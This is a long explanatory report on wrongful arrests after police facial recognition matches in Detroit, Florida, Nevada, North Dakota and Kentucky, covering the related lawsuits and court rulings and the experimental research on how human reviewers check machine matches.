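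BridgeDetroit's account from spring 2026 lists no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's. With so few searches, this is weak evidence that each one has become safer. One of the 40 possible matches in 2023 led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, there was about a two-in-three chance that the 16 possible matches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to no wrongful arrest, even if detectives had not improved how they used them. The drop in searches itself protects people, but the department has published nothing that would show whether it left more violent crimes unsolved.

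The Detroit Police Department reported no searches in breach of its policy in 2025, and its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists none up to mid-February. The department counts these breaches itself. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the settlement, told BridgeDetroit that the stricter policies were having the intended effect, though he thinks the number of searches should be zero. The city has not paid for its own software since 2022 but can request searches from the state police, and says its reports include these searches. When BridgeDetroit tried to check the number with the state police, they quoted $1,000 for the records.

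### The audit

The agreement gave the department's civil rights division 180 days to review every case since February 2017 in which a face search had produced a lead and police had then made an arrest or obtained a warrant by 10 August 2023. For each case, the auditors had to record whether police had held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If a case rested only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, the department had to notify the prosecutor. Active investigations had to meet the new rules before any arrest, which closed the gap that had left Williams's old warrant in force.

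The audit was due in December 2024. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that it was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The number of unsupported arrests is therefore not public, nor is the number of notices sent to prosecutors, if any. The agreement does not require the department to publish the results or contact the people it arrested. Someone imprisoned because of a match and a line-up would learn that the arrest was unsupported only if a prosecutor passed the notice on.

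## Lawsuits in Florida, Nevada, North Dakota and Kentucky

Detroit's rules don't apply elsewhere in the United States, where people arrested after a false match often have to sue to find out what happened. Much of the public detail about the newer cases comes from their lawyers. The fullest account is of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024, police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home.

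ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) opened Dillon's lawsuit on 10 June, and the ACLU filed an amended version on 13 July. Both give only his side. His lawyers quote police notes, the warrant application and body camera footage, which the defendants will find hard to dispute. They make many other claims "upon information and belief", meaning they think these are true but cannot yet prove them.

### The case against Robert Dillon

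Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. The restaurant's cameras had filmed a white man in a black jacket with a fur-like fringe. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen. The man's face in his pictures is blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these pictures rather than with stills from the video file.

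The restaurant's manager told Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge of the case, that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. O'Connell sent the pictures to neighbouring forces. On 15 December Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him. O'Connell wrote in his notes that Walters had put the pictures through a facial recognition program, which "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

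O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon remembers saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon says O'Connell replied that he was convinced he had the right man. Dillon then called the police in both cities, and staff at each told him O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax.

In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was completely sure the man was Dillon. Two days later an analyst reported that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. The case file has no entries for the next six months. O'Connell asked for a warrant on 31 July, and a judge signed it the next day.

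A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. When the couple protested, the deputy said it wasn't his investigation. Dillon spent the night in custody and got out by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Both complaints put this 69 days after the arrest, but the dates they give are 59 days apart.

### What a score of 93% means

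Police treated the 93% similarity score as near-certainty, but the manufacturer chose the scale and could have chosen another. Raising every score to the tenth power would turn 93% into 48%, and taking the square root would turn it into 96%. Neither change would affect which people a search returns or their order.

To turn a score into a probability, an officer would need to know how often strangers reach it. Over many searches, the share of candidates at or above a given score who are the right person is

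$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + N f}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the suspect's photograph is in the database, *t* is the chance that it scores that high against the probe image, *N* is the number of photographs of other people, and *f* is the chance that a given one of those scores that high. This example sets *N* at 38.5 million because the database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for Florida's police held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The values used for *p* (80%) and *t* (50%) are invented, as are the values of *f* below.

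| Chance that a stranger's photograph scores 93% or more | Strangers expected at that score per search | Share of such candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.39 | 51% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.04 | 91% |

A score of 93% is very weak evidence in the first row and strong evidence in the last. The police notes that Dillon's lawyers quote do not indicate which row applied to a phone picture of a screen. The lawyers also believe Walters did not pass on how many candidates the search had returned or what the others scored, and they found no sign that O'Connell asked. A second candidate's score of 92.8%, for example, would have shown O'Connell that the software could barely distinguish Dillon from someone else.

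After Dillon sued, the Pinellas office said that facial recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that the officer had been wrong to find probable cause on that basis. The first claim describes the technology fairly, but the office also had an interest in blaming the officer because it was a defendant in the first version of the suit.

### What the judge did not see

O'Connell's warrant application cited the 93% figure and the manager's choice of the same man the software had identified, as though these were separate pieces of evidence. Placing a face search's top lookalike in a line-up makes the line-up unreliable, as the Detroit cases showed.

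According to the complaints, the application left out the number-plate search, Dillon's denial, his scar, the poor quality of the pictures, the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The number-plate result proves little, because the readers do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in another car. The last two omissions are far more damaging, because a man who lives five hours away is most unlikely to be a regular at a burger restaurant, and O'Connell knew both facts when he swore the application.

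His lawyers also object that the manager did not witness the crime, because she was busy and did not hear what the man said to the girl. This objection is weaker, because the police needed to know who the man was. She had served him several times, so she was better placed to identify him than the contractor in Robert Williams's case, who had only watched a video.

To defeat the warrant, Dillon has to show that O'Connell misled the judge at least recklessly, which Porcha Woodruff failed to show about the officer in her Detroit case. Dillon is better placed than Woodruff because O'Connell himself ordered the number-plate search and heard the denial. If Dillon succeeds, the court corrects the warrant application by adding what O'Connell left out, then decides whether it would still have justified an arrest.

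The second part is harder to predict. Courts generally accept one credible witness as enough for probable cause, and the defendants can point to a manager who knew the suspect by sight and said she was certain. Dillon argues that she was certain because the software had searched for someone who looked like the suspect. If the court rejects that argument, the case will depend on whether the distance and the regular visits outweigh her word.

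Police also had ways to look for the man who actually approached the girl. He did not order at the counter, so he had probably used an app linked to a phone number or bank card. A regular customer should also appear on older footage, perhaps more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe nobody checked the app orders or the older footage.

### Two versions of the complaint

The June complaint names Pinellas sheriff Bob Gualtieri as a defendant and states as fact that the search ran on his system. It cites a 2016 study in which he answered "No, not really" when asked whether his office audited searches for misuse. The July version drops him and refers only to "an FRT database" (facial recognition technology). It adds that the Jacksonville Beach police policy gives no guidance on results from any system other than the Pinellas one.

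The lawyers do not explain the change, but they probably no longer had firm grounds for saying which software produced the 93%. The change shows how little a wrongly arrested man can find out about how he was identified. Nearly two years after his arrest, even with help from a national campaign group and a commercial law firm, Dillon could not name the program used.

The lawyers also hedged their claim that O'Connell did no work on the case for six months. They stated it outright in June, but in July they made it "upon information and belief". They added that he never recorded the phone call with Dillon in his file, so the only account of it so far is Dillon's.

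The evidence against Walters is weaker than the evidence against O'Connell, because the complaints quote O'Connell's notes of the email rather than the email itself. The claim that Walters was reckless has some force if he wrote "93% match" with no warning, but it mostly fails if he sent a candidate list with the usual caution and O'Connell shortened it.

### After the charges

Clearing Dillon's record took nearly a year. His police photograph stayed on the county's website until a television reporter intervened, and copies remained on commercial sites. He could not work for about a month and fell behind with his rent. His lawyers say that no police force has apologised, and that Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges. The city's police said only that the decision to pursue a warrant belongs to the prosecutors, who were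 relying on what O'Connell had told them.

Dillon is asking for damages and a court order requiring the city and the sheriff to adopt safeguards. His pictures probably remain in the database. A deputy investigating a bar fight in April 2023 had already identified him as a suspect through a face search, so another search could well return his picture.

Another Florida case shows that an expungement order may not clear a person's record. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on a 38-year-old man, whom she calls Nick, caught up in a botched investigation by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report that should have been removed remained. A court order also separated him from his daughter.

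### When a city is liable

An American city is not liable for an officer's violation of the Constitution merely because it employs the officer. The victim must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city showed "deliberate indifference" to the likely result of failing to train its officers. The distinction matters for reform because an officer who loses a case cannot change the rules other officers follow.

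Dillon's lawyers rely on the city's written policy. It describes face search results as "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", without explaining what that involves. An officer could think a line-up was enough, and O'Connell apparently did. The lawyers also argue that six publicised wrongful arrests elsewhere should have warned the city. That argument is weaker because courts ordinarily look for a pattern of violations within the same force.

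Two other cases involve the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In 2015 one of its analysts named Willie Lynch to detectives as the likely seller of $50 of crack cocaine, although the software had reported low confidence. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for a car theft in Jacksonville. Dillon's lawyers allege that the office's only evidence was an "85% match" and a line-up. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

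Richardson's arrest came too late to have warned the sheriff, T.K. Waters, before Dillon's, but it undermines the idea that Dillon's was a one-off. It is also in tension with Waters's public statement that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if a detective offered him a face match as probable cause.

In Reno, Nevada, Jason Killinger is suing after a casino's own facial recognition system confused him with someone else and a police officer arrested him. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, his amended complaint summarises the January 2026 testimony of the officer, named Jager. Jager took full responsibility and said that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and he had none.

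Rules for police searches, such as Detroit's, do not apply to a private system like this one. A casino chooses its own threshold and watchlist, and an audit of the police force's searches would not include the match. However, Killinger has an advantage over Woodruff and Dillon because the officer arrested him without a warrant and so cannot cite one as a defense.

Killinger's lawyers blame the city's practice, not just one officer's mistake. Jager's testimony could help either side. If he knew that a match needed corroboration, the city can argue that it had taught him the rule and he ignored it. To win against the city, Killinger needs evidence that other officers made similar arrests and that their superiors tolerated them.

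### Jail across a state line

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She was arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo. The city now faces a lawsuit.

She was held much longer than Dillon partly because she was arrested in one state and wanted in another. In such cases, the courts where the person is arrested normally check that the papers are in order and that the prisoner is the person named in them, without re-examining the evidence. After a false match, the prisoner passes this identity check because the police put the wrong person's name on the warrant. She can argue that she was not in the other state when the crime happened, but the burden of proof is heavy. Most states have adopted a uniform law that allows a court to hold somebody for up to 90 days while the other state completes the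 paperwork.

At least four of the people on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests lived in a different state from the police who wanted them. They include Lipps, Richardson, Randal Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on behalf of Louisiana, and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother wanted in Maryland. Yu and Wessler write in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that Williams had never been to Maryland. A search of a nationwide database will often return a lookalike who lives far from the crime. When a suspect lives far away, police should therefore check where the person was that day before they seek a warrant.

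### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Police had jailed Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

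Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also thought there was good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he got Osorio's name.

The wording overstates what the software does. A face search reports only that two faces are alike, and the detective draws any conclusion about who committed the crime. But the rule itself is sound, and it puts into constitutional terms what police departments have long told officers in their policies, including, according to Osorio's complaint, the department in Florence.

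Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right so clearly established at the time that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. It often defeats claims involving new technology, because an officer can say that no earlier case dealt with it. Kilmer made a similar argument, but Meredith refused him immunity at this stage.

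A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer can ask for immunity again once both sides have exchanged evidence, and officials can usually appeal a refusal before trial. Nobody has yet decided whether the match was his only evidence, what he told the judge who signed the warrant, or whether he owes Osorio anything.

The ruling does not bind other judges either. A single federal trial judge's decision does not usually make a right "clearly established", so a detective in the next case could still claim that the law was uncertain. If Kilmer appeals and loses, the Sixth Circuit's decision would also bind federal judges in Michigan, including those who hear cases against Detroit's police.

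The rule's reach depends on how courts interpret "uncorroborated". By the ACLU's count, in more than half of the known cases police showed a witness a set of photographs and the witness picked the wrong person. If a court accepts such a line-up as corroboration, the rule would not have helped most of these people, and it might not help Dillon. Detroit's settlement, by contrast, bars arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

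### The fifteen known cases

The ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026, up from at least seven in April 2024. The amended complaint names 14 of them, including Dillon's. The fifteenth may be Lynch's, although a Florida appeal court upheld his conviction. The table lists the other 13 in order of arrest, using the ACLU's dates.

| Person | Police who relied on the match | Arrest | First publicly reported | Months between |
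|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | February 2023 | 11 |
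| Randal Reid | Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |

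Five of these cases became public in the first half of 2026, but the arrests were spread more evenly, with between one and three in every year from 2019 to 2025, including Dillon's. The typical case took eight months to become public and one took nearly five years, so the figures for 2024 onwards will probably rise and may yet show a real increase.

The count is certainly too low. At most one of its cases is unnamed, so it must leave out Killinger, Osorio or both, and Nick's case would probably add another. It is also tiny compared with the number of searches, since the Pinellas system alone ran about 8,000 a month, or 96,000 a year, according to the 2016 study. Either very few searches end in a wrongful arrest or very few wrongful arrests come to light. Dillon's lawyers believe the office does not track what happens after a search.

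The amended complaint does not give anyone's race. The six people whose cases were public before 2024 (Parks, Oliver, Robert Williams, Sawyer, Reid and Woodruff) are all Black, which did much to shape the American debate. Later cases are less uniform. For example, police mistook Dillon for a man they described as white.

All six people on the list of mistaken arrests were Black. The list is evidence of who the mistakes have harmed, but it is poor evidence of bias in the software. Three of the six arrests were in Detroit, where nearly all searches are for Black suspects, so errors there would fall on Black people even if the software treated every group alike. If half the searches elsewhere were for Black suspects, the chance that the other three would all be Black would be one in eight. Laboratory tests on balanced sets of faces are a much better guide to bias in the software.

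Parks and Reid both sued for malicious prosecution. Parks had spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have checked. His federal case began in 2021, two years after his arrest, and Reid's case in Louisiana began in 2024, also about two years after his arrest. The ACLU cites both suits as warnings that other forces should have heeded, but does not give their outcomes or mention any policy change that followed. The Detroit suits took three to four years to produce a payment, and only Robert Williams's settlement included rules that a court can enforce.

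### What a defendant can find out

A person charged with a crime after a face search can challenge the search only if he knows about it. In Dillon's case the detective advertised the search and exaggerated its result. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and others, concerns an Ohio murder case in which the detective did not mention the face search when he applied for a search warrant. He wrote that police had "received an identification" of the defendant from a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence between agencies. The identification was a face search that had returned several people, and the detective had been warned that it was only a lead.

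ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* reports that the trial judge threw out all the evidence from the search of Tolbert's property. The prosecutors appealed. Both organisations support the defendant, but the facts they describe should worry prosecutors too, because the detective may have ruined a murder case by hiding the source of his lead. An honest warrant application, with some independent evidence, might have saved it.

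Defendants who know about the search also need its details. The candidate list matters most because it contains other people who resemble the culprit, one of whom may be guilty. The probe image shows whether the face was clear enough to search, and an edited copy would show that an analyst altered it. An expert can use the software's name and version to look up its test results.

Florida's courts refused Lynch this kind of information. The analyst in his case testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives admitted during the appeal that they had never received the pictures of the other candidates.

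New Jersey's Appellate Division took the other view in *State v. Arteaga* in June 2023. New York police had run a face search for a New Jersey force investigating a robbery, and witnesses had then picked Francisco Arteaga from sets of photographs. He asked for the identity and error rates of the software, the original and edited probe images, the candidates' ranks and scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeal judges reversed that decision, reasoning that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the details would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen them.

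When a face search chose the person whom witnesses later identified, the defendant cannot properly test their evidence without details of the search. That reasoning answers the usual objection that the search is only a lead and the prosecution will never put it before the jury. But the ruling applies only in New Jersey, and only to people whose cases last long enough for the two sides to exchange evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon 17 days after he pleaded not guilty, and he then had to sue to ask how the search had worked.

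## Experiments on people who check a machine's match

In São Paulo, London, South Wales and Detroit, someone compared the two faces before police acted on a match, but police still stopped or jailed the wrong people. Psychologists have run experiments that help explain why. People who check matches may be unable to tell similar strangers apart, they may defer to the machine, or they may not look for evidence beyond the two faces. All three problems are often called automation bias, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

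### Telling strangers apart

Most people easily recognise a friend, even in a bad photograph. They are much worse at deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger, a task called unfamiliar-face matching. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) note in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that people get up to 20% of these decisions wrong, even when the photographs are good and evenly lit.

A candidate list makes the task harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the kind of list that Australian passport staff check for fraud. Software from Cognitec, which also makes the search software for Britain's Police National Database, searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of those faces with an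 older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide the applicant was not there.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check these lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching a single fraud. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day but did no better than people who had never seen one, and length of service made no difference to their scores. Individual staff members scored between 20% and 85%.

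Checkers also make mistakes when they see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with people standing in front of them. São Paulo's guards face much the same task when a patrol reaches the person the camera picked out.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an experiment in which professional face examiners checked lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, they found the right person less often and picked the wrong one more often. The list in Robert Williams's Detroit case had 243 faces, and the Michigan State Police examiner chose the ninth. The paper also cites an experiment which found that people did worse with lists from more accurate software, because the wrong faces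 looked more like the right one.

Raising the match threshold has a similar side effect, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four commercial products on about nine million pairs of photos of different people and selected the highest-scoring pairs within three threshold bands, from loose to strict. Then 801 untrained people each judged twelve pairs, three of which showed the same person, without knowing the software's decision. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest.

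A strict threshold is still much safer. The strictest band contained about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest. Reviewers accepted about two and a half times as large a share of them, so about one-fortieth as many got past both the software and the reviewer. But a force that raises its threshold should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between the four products, although the products were about equally accurate on their own. Before buying one, a force could test which product's mistakes its own staff are best at spotting.

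All these experiments used clear photographs. Police often start with a blurred or distant image of a face, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that few researchers have measured how far human accuracy falls as resolution drops.

### Deferring to the machine

To separate deference to a machine from the difficulty of the task, researchers have to show the same faces with and without the machine's verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers twelve pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the labels came from a computer. Others believed the labels came from a person, and a control group saw no labels. Each pair had one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the other label for the rest, so the labels were unrelated to the truth.

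| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted as a match | Different-person pairs accepted as a match | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns separate ability from willingness to say "match". If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people accept, *F* the share of different-person pairs they accept, and *z* the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

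$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher *d′* means that people tell the two kinds of pair apart better, and a higher *c* means that they want more resemblance before they answer "same". The labels did not significantly change *d′*, but they did change *c*. A "same" label lowered the resemblance volunteers required, much as an operator might lower the software's threshold.

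Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the different-person pairs when they saw no label, and a "same" label added about six percentage points. In this experiment, then, the difficulty of the faces caused about three-quarters of the wrong acceptances that followed a "same" label. An officer who did not see the machine's verdict would still make those errors.

People can defer more to a machine's verdict when they have little time or can see only part of a face. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and answered again. The verdict improved their accuracy most when they had the least time, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times. Barragan, Howard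 and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that a verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. Both conditions arise with police cameras, since passers-by move on within seconds and suspects wear hats and hoods.

Telling people to ignore the machine may not help. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, participants followed the labels on the screen even though the researchers had told them not to. Police forces that print "investigative lead only" on a search report rely on the same kind of instruction.

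A colleague's opinion can have the same effect as a machine's. The judgements of Howard and colleagues' volunteers shifted just as much when they thought a person had written the label, although more of them distrusted people than computers. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a 2025 experiment, participants were told what a super-recogniser, someone with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, had supposedly decided. Their decisions moved towards that verdict, and participants who were good with faces were no less influenced. In Detroit, a second analyst and a manager confirmed the choice of Porcha Woodruff, but if they knew whom the first analyst had chosen, their agreement added little evidence that she was the right person.

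### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used a task closer to police work. They gave 149 American adults two simulated searches, each with a picture of a real suspect and pictures of three candidates who were all presumably innocent. In one search, they randomly assigned the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

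Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the suspect, at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.20 for the candidate with a score of 84. But the scores did not change whom they chose, since each of the three candidates received about a third of the choices. Background information had a weak effect on ratings but a strong one on choices. In the search that included it, 43 of the 84 people who picked somebody chose the man with the criminal record.

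Another 22 picked the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. The participants had the man's alibi and did not use it. Of all the results here, this is the closest to what happened in Jacksonville Beach, where Detective O'Connell knew that the suspect was a regular customer and that Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

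The study has weaknesses. Only 14% of participants passed the attention check as the researchers had planned it, and the researchers kept the rest in the analysis. Scores always appeared with white faces and biographies with Black faces, so race might explain part of the difference between the two searches. Participants were also members of the public, and no arrest depended on their answers. Even so, 74% of them in one search and 57% in the other identified an innocent man as the criminal, which suggests that many people assume a candidate list must include the right person.

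Seeing the similarity score can also help. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were of different people. One group saw the software's similarity score and knew that the threshold was 0.5, while the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate overall, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the software. People who saw scores gave less weight to the software when a score was close to the threshold.

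The two results are compatible. Mueller and colleagues' scores came from a real, highly accurate system, and participants had learned how to read them. Stewart and Kukucka assigned their scores at random, so a high score carried no information about the face.

Mueller and colleagues also found that participants trusted the machine too little. The software got every pair right, and participants knew it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, yet they all did worse than the software because they overruled some of its correct answers. On clear photographs, a human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

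### Officers in London's early trials

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, provide the best field evidence on officers who, unlike volunteers at a screen, check matches while a suspect may be walking away. They observed six live deployments in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019, mostly from the control room.

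| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts that the researchers could analyse | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers judged the match credible | 26 |
| of these, person lost in the crowd | 4 |
| of these, person stopped, wrong match | 14 |
| of these, person stopped, correct match | 8 |

The widely reported 81% error rate counts all but the eight confirmed alerts as wrong, including 16 that officers rejected without checking anyone's identity. The officers' decisions are more useful here. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts and stopped people over the other 14. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong.

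Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". It came more from how the force organised the work than from blind faith in the software. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while still deciding whether the match was credible, and each time officers tried to stop the person. At Romford, when people in the van disagreed, the practice was to intervene.

Officers on the street also had handheld devices that showed alerts, along with possible matches below the system's threshold. They never overruled a control room decision to stop somebody, but they often overruled a decision not to. On at least five occasions the street officers made the decisive choice, and they were right twice. In one of the other three cases, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later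 judged the match not credible.

Time pressure explains much of this. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person reached them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the control room more time to think, but also made it easier to lose the person. Mixed messages in briefings did not help either. Officers were told that an alert alone never confirmed an identity, but at one briefing an officer also called the technology "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

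These 42 alerts came from an early trial, and the force has since changed its practice. Most of the improvement in London may have come from raising the threshold from 0.55 in the trials to 0.64 now. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, where no wrong or rejected match scored above 0.61. If the current software's scores are comparable, today's threshold would have removed all those mistakes without relying on anyone's judgement, but it would also have removed five of the eight correct matches.

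### What trained examiners can do

Some people are much better at this task. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested people and four algorithms on 20 very difficult pairs of faces. The 184 participants included 87 trained face specialists, according to ID Tech Wire's *Facial Recognition Most Effective When Humans and Machines Put Their Heads Together*. Forensic examiners and super-recognisers clearly outperformed both students and fingerprint examiners, whose skill at comparing patterns only partly carried over to faces. The best algorithm did better than the typical examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings.

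This is strong evidence that people and machines can work well together, but the examiner and the machine rated the pairs separately. The researchers combined the ratings afterwards, so a mistake by one did not affect the other's rating. In a police search, the officer judges a face that the software has already selected as similar.

Police operators differ from these examiners in other ways. Examiners in the study worked in their own laboratories with professional tools, and many prepare evidence for court, where the other side can question it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face searches had completed training in how to use them, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

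Howard and colleagues point out that forensic examiners may have weeks or months to review face images, while London's officers had seconds. The examiners in the experiments also had clearer pictures than a detective usually gets from a shop camera. An examiner gains nothing from answering "same", but an operator who rejects a match may let a wanted person go, and a detective who rejects one may lose the only lead.

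### Remedies for each problem

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Telling strangers apart | Training | Small and inconsistent gains |
| Telling strangers apart | Selecting staff by test | Clear gains in laboratory tests |
| Telling strangers apart, deference | Independent second review | Combining separate judgements works in the laboratory |
| Deference | Hiding scores and ranks | Indirect, mainly from fingerprints |
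| Not looking for other evidence | Required corroboration | None of these experiments tested it |

Selecting able reviewers looks more promising than training them. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports that super-recognisers scored 76% on White and colleagues' candidate lists, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. However, even a gifted reviewer may defer to the first reviewer's answer if they know it.

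A second review works only if the reviewers judge separately and the force has a sensible rule for disagreements. The untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' strictest band accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers made independent errors, the results would be as follows.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21% | 67% |
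| Police act if either reviewer accepts | 38% | 89% |
| Police act only if both accept | 4% | 45% |

London's practice at Romford resembled the second row, where adding a reviewer makes wrongful stops more likely. The rule in the third row would help less with real reviewers than the table suggests, because the same lookalikes tend to fool everyone. It would also reject many correct matches. That may be acceptable for a search that leads to an arrest at somebody's home, but it is harder to accept when a dangerous person is walking past.

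The best test of the effect of rank is an experiment on fingerprint examiners that Stewart and Kukucka describe. Researchers shuffled the search results without telling the examiners, who spent longer on whichever print appeared first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Stewart and Kukucka therefore want face search systems to hide scores and shuffle candidates, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Mueller and colleagues' result is a reason to show the reviewer the score and its threshold afterwards, so that they can see when the software's match was uncertain.

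Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. Each time a reviewer chose one, the force would know the reviewer had made a mistake. This would give forces a running estimate of their reviewers' error rate, which none of the forces in these cases has published.

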